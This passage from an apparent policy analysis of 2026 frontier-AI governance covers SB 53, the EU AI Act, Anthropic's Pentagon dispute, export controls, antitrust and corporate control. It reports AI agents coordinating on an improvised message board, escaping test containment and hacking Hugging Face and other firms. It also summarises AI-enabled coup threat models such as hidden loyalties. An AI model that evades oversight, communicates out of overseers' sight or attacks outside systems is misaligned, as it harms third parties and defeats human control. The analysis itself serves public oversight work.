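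| Revenue test | Main duties apply above $500 million a year | None |
| Main disclosures | A public safety framework, a public report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents | Technical documents for regulators on request, a public summary of training data, and reports of serious incidents |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
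| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 and older models exempt until August 2027 |
| Can an official stop a release? | No | Yes, within the EU |

Grok 4, trained with roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, exceeds both thresholds. Mistral Large 4, at an estimated 1.8 × 10²⁵, exceeds only the European one. The penalties differ even more. SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, so a European fine could reach about $560 million if the Commission counted the whole company's revenue. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for any leading developer, although a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more.

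SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework and penalizes it for breaking that framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The Not For Private Gain coalition calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The new document leaves out the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical capability, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. OpenAI still has the Preparedness Framework, but the coalition doubts OpenAI's commitment to the promises that appear only there.

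The reporting rule also has a high threshold. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills at least 50 people, involves chemical or biological weapons, or causes more than $1 billion in losses through theft or damage. The incidents developers must report generally involve actual harm to people. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but nobody died. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked for advice on making developers report more of the cases in which they lose control of a model.

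In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A developer that gets an audit may reduce its legal liability. Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 whether California should require auditors inside the laboratories and a tested "kill switch" for frontier models. The order requires neither, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

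The European Commission has a stronger power under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. But the order would cover only the European market, so the developer could keep selling the model in the United States and use it to train the next one. Neither law lets an official order a general pause in training.

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models. On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that calls for four layers of safeguards:

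- internal controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board

The accord, which President Donald Trump called "morally binding," creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* reports that it gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. Mark Zuckerberg circulated the first version, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The outside auditor could make a real difference, because several signatories had no regular one. The board committee would add little at Meta or SpaceX, where the founder can replace its members.

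### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The federal government was much more forceful when it acted as a customer. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

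In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on February 26. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk." On March 6 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

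Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The statute in her case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary," and she held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Lin noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic while calling it a danger.

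The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation and upheld it two to one on September 25. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. It had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that motive didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

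The two sides disagreed most about whether the Pentagon needed the designation. Its lawyer told the appeals court that Anthropic might add new restrictions and that the department had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who distrusts a product can simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Canceling the contract would have ended the Pentagon's direct use of Claude, but contractors could still have built the model into military systems. That is a reasonable argument for restricting contractors, but it does not explain why officials had to present a known contract term as a security threat. The majority's reading could also cover any supplier whose software refuses a lawful request.

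On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed decisions that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, Lin's order blocks one designation and the other remains in force. The Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude for military work, but contractors can use it for other work and other federal agencies can still buy it.

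The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop its two restrictions. The contract was worth about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so Anthropic could afford to lose it. A smaller company that depended on military sales would have found it much harder to refuse.

Law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that Anthropic's structure left it less room to compromise. Its trust exists to oversee the company's mission, while OpenAI can present a military contract as funding for its Foundation's charitable work. The argument is plausible, but Amodei's convictions explain the refusal equally well, and there is no public evidence that the trust took part in the decision.

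### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. The Associated Press also reported the order, in a story Broadband Breakfast ran as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

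The warning that led to the order apparently came from one of Anthropic's own investors. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, but by passing on this information it helped take the company's best public model off the market. Other accounts differ. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised that concern with it.

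The legal basis for the order was uncertain. The department had advised businesses in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power already. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes a lawsuit in which an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada argued that the department had exceeded its authority.

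On June 26 the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored worldwide access to Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Officials had kept a frontier model off the market for more than two weeks without a law on model releases. Also on June 26, another developer said it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Such a request is technically voluntary, but harder to refuse after the government has forced a competitor's model offline.

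### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Anthropic is willing to slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, so that promise depends partly on what competitors can legally agree to. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman argued that safety work does not need to wait for one.

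On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The week before, several industry leaders had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Public statements can be evidence of an agreement but do not prove one, since each leader may have reached the same view independently. If the subscribers proved an agreement, they could claim three times their losses.

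A good safety reason might not protect a joint pause from an antitrust challenge. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Developers that share information about how models escape from test environments run little antitrust risk, because the information does not limit what anyone sells. An agreement not to release a stronger model before a certain date is much riskier.

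In November most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, without letting a few powerful companies coordinate more widely. But it would not prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers', so a joint pause would be legally safer if a law required it. Developers can ask Congress together for such a law, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

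### A check on developers or a rival for control

Government may be the only outside check on some of these companies. Shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg or remove Musk, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they oversee. A subpoena or a European recall order binds a company regardless of who holds the votes. Even the export order can be read as a check of this kind, since officials believed a dangerous capability was available and got the model withdrawn the same evening.

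But the federal government also wants to use the technology itself. *License To Model* describes a policy of seeking unrestricted government use of AI, including in war, while limiting what others can get. The Pentagon, for example, penalized a company for its safety restrictions. Trump has called the proposals for a slowdown a "conspiracy," so federal power over developers does not necessarily make them more cautious. If the government accepted OpenAI's proposal to give it 5 percent of each leading developer, it would also profit from the companies it was supposed to restrain.

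Which description fits better depends on which officials are acting and how openly. Bonta has to prove his case against OpenAI in court, where the company can answer him. The Commerce Department acted through an unpublished letter. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can become a set of rules before the public can comment. Judges can correct officials who go too far, but Lin took almost six months to reach a final ruling on the Pentagon's first designation, while the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks.

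## Who makes the main decisions, and the dispute over concentration

Governments can punish a frontier developer or delay its products, but people inside the company make most of the important choices, and often one person can make them alone. The table shows who decides four questions at the five largest American developers, and who can block each decision. The number is the size of the smallest group that can make the decision if nobody else blocks it. For Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, the last two columns refer to the listed parent company.

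| Developer | Releasing a risky model | Pausing training | Replacing the chief executive | Selling the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1: Sam Altman or his delegate. The Foundation's safety committee or the company's board can block it. | 1: Altman. The board can overrule him. | 6 of the eight directors who are not employees. Any three of them can block it. | 6 people who sit on both boards, plus Microsoft and SoftBank. The Foundation can block it. |
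| Anthropic | 1: probably Dario Amodei. The board can block it. | 1: probably Amodei. The board can overrule him. | 4 of seven directors. The founders' three directors can block it if the seventh seat is empty. | 6: four directors and four founders, with two people in both groups. Four founders can block it. |
| Google DeepMind | 1: Sundar Pichai. Alphabet's board can block it. | 1: Pichai. The board can overrule him. | 6 of ten directors, or Larry Page and Sergey Brin if they first replace the board. | 6 directors, including Page and Brin, who can block it together. |
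| Meta | 1: Mark Zuckerberg. The board can object, but he can replace it. | 1: Zuckerberg, with the same exception. | 7 of 12 directors, but Zuckerberg can replace them. | 7 directors, including Zuckerberg, who can block it alone. |
| SpaceXAI | 1: Elon Musk. He elects most of the board that could object. | 1: Musk, with the same exception. | 1: Musk. Nobody can remove him against his will. | Musk and a majority of the directors. He can block it alone. |

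Selling OpenAI requires the votes of five of the company's nine directors and six of the Foundation's 11. Nine people sit on both boards, so the same six people could provide both majorities. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank together have nearly 60 percent, enough to approve a merger. At Anthropic, Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors and founders, which reduces the count from eight people to six.

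If the chief executive wants to release a model, stopping it takes more people than releasing it. At OpenAI it would take a majority of the safety committee or five of the nine directors, at Anthropic four of the seven directors, and at Alphabet six of the ten. Those people would have to learn of the danger and agree to act in time.

Shareholders are unlikely to be able to restrain Musk at SpaceX. Texas law lets the company bar lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3 percent of the stock, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 3 percent stake is worth $45 billion, compared with the $2 million needed to challenge how Anthropic's directors balance competing interests. Musk has enough control of SpaceX that nobody could remove him, which is more than he said he wanted at Tesla. There, he wanted enough control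 to guide the company well, but not so much that he couldn't be removed "if I go crazy."

### Why boards with formal power may not use it

Directors work part-time and get most of their information from the managers they oversee, who may not know about a danger either. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on an improvised internal message board on May 12, 2026. A team at the company noticed but did not understand the significance. OpenAI disclosed the resulting attack on Hugging Face on July 21, 70 days after the messages began. It had realized that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in.

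The California Department of Justice's November complaint against OpenAI suggests how much a board might miss. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. Directors have stronger rights than outside investigators, since they can demand company documents and dismiss an executive who refuses, but they have to know what to ask for. OpenAI's safety committee has delayed several models by asking for more data, which suggests that well-informed questions can be as effective as a veto.

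Boards also tend to act after the fact. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 actions over about two and a half days, too many for any board to vote on individually. A board could have adopted a rule in advance, such as requiring automatic monitoring of every test of hacking ability. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on the tests in question, so a rule would have helped only if someone had checked that staff followed it.

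Directors may also be unable to enforce a decision they have the legal right to make. OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Altman in 2023 after most of the staff threatened to leave. Researchers who leave can take their knowledge to a competitor. John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, who led safety, later joined Thinking Machines Lab, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A board that angers its staff can therefore strengthen a rival it considers less careful.

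Safety staff, the people most likely to warn the directors, may also leave. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that his team was "struggling for compute." OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the company's total compute, but the team had no way to enforce the promise.

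Politicians can also put pressure on a board. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on November 12, 2026, as the directors reportedly prepared to remove him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they reinstated him 11 days later, after President Donald Trump lobbied them directly. The directors may also have had good business reasons to reinstate him. But a board that considers dismissing the head of a frontier developer now has to expect pressure from the White House as well as from investors and staff.

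### Employees as a check

Employees often see a danger before directors do, and a company that needs scarce researchers has reason to listen to them. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Three former OpenAI employees say in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* that nearly 400 of their colleagues signed a petition that month for an industry-wide slowdown. By September, Altman, Amodei and Musk had all followed the staff in calling for a slowdown, though they may have had other reasons.

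The three former colleagues are Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around October 1. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI and that had examined the attack. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety work can catch up, and the July letter used it.

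The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. Korbak wrote that the company cited how he had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. He suspects the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

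Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed it for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterward. In their joint letter, the researchers added that she had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, described a breach more serious than their letter suggested. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires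 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It also agreed with the letter's main recommendations, to keep working with outside assessors and to preserve the ability to monitor models.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees who cause it trouble. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to drop METR. That has not happened so far, and METR is among the outside assessors OpenAI announced in November. They also feared that their former colleagues would now keep quiet, which is much harder to check because nobody can count the warnings that employees decide not to give.

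American law gives such employees little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report illegal conduct, but many dangerous AI practices are legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down because of press coverage rather than the law.

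California's SB 53 goes further, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer who discovered the same danger by chance would not qualify. The law covers warnings to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. Even a safety researcher could therefore lack protection for the kind of conversation that Korbak says he lost his job over.

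The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect all current and former employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would not settle disputes about motive. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

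### The case against concentration

Critics of concentration worry first about accountability. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology companies, published *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque. Lévesque (2026) notes that all three companies claim to benefit humanity and that each has a different legal structure. She concludes that these differences matter little because developing AI takes enormous amounts of capital, and she thinks the companies resolve any conflict between mission and money in favor of money.

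The record supports a weaker version of that conclusion. OpenAI's committee has delayed models, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract rather than drop two restrictions on Claude's use. These decisions put the mission ahead of revenue, but they were small sacrifices for companies of this size. When keeping a safeguard would have required a larger sacrifice, the companies usually changed it. OpenAI removed its profit caps, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not.

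Concentration can also make governments dependent on the companies they regulate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, but this dependence may influence how severe a penalty officials ask for.

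AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* warns more broadly that the industry's current path takes decisions away from the people AI affects and makes the systems harder for them to understand, whether or not the technology works well. More developers would not necessarily fix this, because companies controlled by their founders would still exclude the public, however many there were. A single company that answered to an elected body might include the public.

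Another worry is that a few companies with similar methods will make the same mistakes, and the summer of 2026 provided some evidence of this. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models had attacked Hugging Face, and that nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. Meta's models also got into another organization's systems, so at least three of the five developers failed to contain models they were testing. But having more developers might not have prevented this, because new companies hire from the leaders and copy their methods, and a small one would probably have fewer security staff.

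The most serious worry is that someone could use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, and those helpers can refuse. If AI systems could do the helpers' work, a small group could act without them. The paper describes three ways this might happen:

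- A leader replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- Someone with access to training gives a model a hidden loyalty, which it keeps when a government or army later uses it.
- A small group has sole use of abilities, such as hacking or military planning, that nobody else can match.

The number of developers matters most for the third route. A developer can have sole use of an ability only if it is well ahead, and at present none is. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models are roughly level, and Chinese developers are only months behind. Developers have stronger models they haven't released, so the true gaps may be larger. The gaps could also grow quickly if one company automated its research first. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making such automation the core of the company's business plan.

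The risk of hidden loyalties in an AI model depends more on who can change the model unnoticed than on how many developers exist. A government that bought all its AI from one company would face this risk even if that company had 20 competitors. Buying from several developers and letting outsiders inspect the models would reduce the risk, even with no new frontier developers.

In an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that a safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed." They compared AI with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws rather than a ban on driving. But broad release only spreads the use of AI, because people can use a model without having any say in what OpenAI trains next.

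### The case for fewer developers

The main argument for concentration is that a few companies can agree to be careful more easily than many can. Suppose each developer would keep a promise to pause with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* of them keep it is

0.9^*n*

which is 81 percent for two developers, 59 percent for five and 35 percent for ten. Real developers don't decide independently, since each watches the others, so one defection could quickly lead to more.

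Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a fuller version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. They found that extra teams can make disaster more likely, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Hostility between the teams also increases the danger, because each team is then more determined to stop the others from winning.

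The events of 2026 give this argument limited support. Five chief executives can, at least initially, pause training at the five largest American developers, and three of them called for a slowdown within a few months of the July attack. Leaders of all five companies also signed the White House accord in September. Bringing 50 companies together would have been much harder. But The Straits Times reported that Zuckerberg did not want to slow down. The accord is voluntary, and no joint pause followed. Even five companies could not agree on a pause that required everyone's consent, and antitrust law made a binding agreement legally risky.

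Concentration might also help by giving each company more money and less fear of being overtaken. Money is no longer the main obstacle at Anthropic. What a developer needs in order to delay is a lead. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a delay of three months costs about 3.5 points:

14 × (3 ÷ 12) = 3.5

Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead would have been large enough to allow such a delay if OpenAI had released nothing new, but GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week after Fable's release. Even a two-week delay would have let OpenAI release first. When the two leading developers are this close, neither has much room to be careful on its own, however rich it is.

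OpenAI and Anthropic could be more careful if they acted together. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind, both companies could wait three months and keep half of that lead, as long as Google, Meta and SpaceX did not pass them. The lead would shrink further if the Chinese developers sped up or if the leaders had been helping them by publishing their methods.

How much another competitor would intensify the race depends on how close it is to the leaders. Mistral trains its models with far less compute than they do, so it hardly affects how fast OpenAI works. A third company level with OpenAI and Anthropic would add significant pressure, but two are already enough for an intense race. Even in a market of two, Anthropic would have a reason to hurry, because according to thezvi it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up AI development.

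The argument for fewer developers is therefore strongest for a single developer with a long lead, since it would have nobody to race, but a seizure of power would also be easiest in that situation. Anyone who wants fewer developers in order to reduce racing has to explain who would restrain those that remain. Judging by the table, one or two people at most of these companies would be hard to restrain. Stronger checks inside each company avoid this trade-off because they make leaders more accountable without adding a competitor.

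### What each remedy would change

**Enforceable missions.** A law could let attorneys general or charities sue any frontier developer that neglected its stated public purpose. At present they have this kind of power mainly over OpenAI, because its parent is a charity. The law would add a possible challenger to every decision in the table, but lawsuits would be slow, and judges would still hesitate to second-guess informed directors. A specific duty, such as "no release without the safety committee's written approval," would be much easier to enforce than a promise to benefit humanity. SpaceX and Meta have no comparable mission, so the law would have to give them one.

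Giving independent directors their own staff is the most direct way to address the information problem. A staff of 20 analysts at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 0.04 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The analysts could read incident logs, interview researchers in confidence and tell directors which questions to ask. They would need protection from being fired by the managers they examined. This would help most at OpenAI and Anthropic, where outside directors have real power to act on what they learn. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder could replace any director who became inconvenient.

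**Disclosure duties.** Disclosure leaves the same people in charge but gives directors, employees and officials more information to act on. Promises to disclose are not enough by themselves. In September 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

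The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organizations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. But the bill would also bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If federal officials then did little, the public could be left without state enforcement.

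Some disclosures could make racing worse. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Reports of accidents and failed safeguards carry less of this risk than reports of a company's rate of progress.

SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster in California. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s would cost about $18 million a year, and university researchers could use them to test the largest open models. Renting 100,000 would cost about $1.75 billion a year, enough for two training runs the size of Grok 4's. If experiments took nine-tenths of the research compute, as they do at OpenAI, a public competitor at the frontier would need closer to $18 billion a year. A modest public cluster would therefore let more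 people examine AI without increasing the number who decide what to train.

**Antitrust action.** Authorities could block a merger between two frontier developers, or make Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia give up their stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. That would leave the industry with more independent owners. It might also end some odd relationships, such as Anthropic's reliance on SpaceX for computing capacity. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* notes that AI companies are both rivals and sources of revenue for each other. But separating owners would not change any of the names in the first two columns of the table, and a breakup that created another frontier developer could intensify the race.

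**Licensing.** Under a license requirement, a company would need an official's approval before training or releasing a model above some level of capability. Of these remedies, only licensing would add an outside veto over release at all five companies, including those where the founder can't be outvoted. Congress has considered milder versions. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a framework for testing frontier models before release, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful systems. According to Lau and colleagues, the Trump administration also considered an independent regulator with industry input, modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised more oversight but have not settled on a plan.

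Licensing would probably increase concentration, because OpenAI can afford lawyers and months of testing more easily than a startup can. Requiring licenses only above a training compute threshold would exempt most small developers, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with less compute. Licensing would also give the government a power it could use for its own purposes, as critics say the Pentagon did with its rules on suppliers. Lawmakers could limit that danger by making officials publish their reasons and give the developer time to respond, neither of which the Commerce Department did when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
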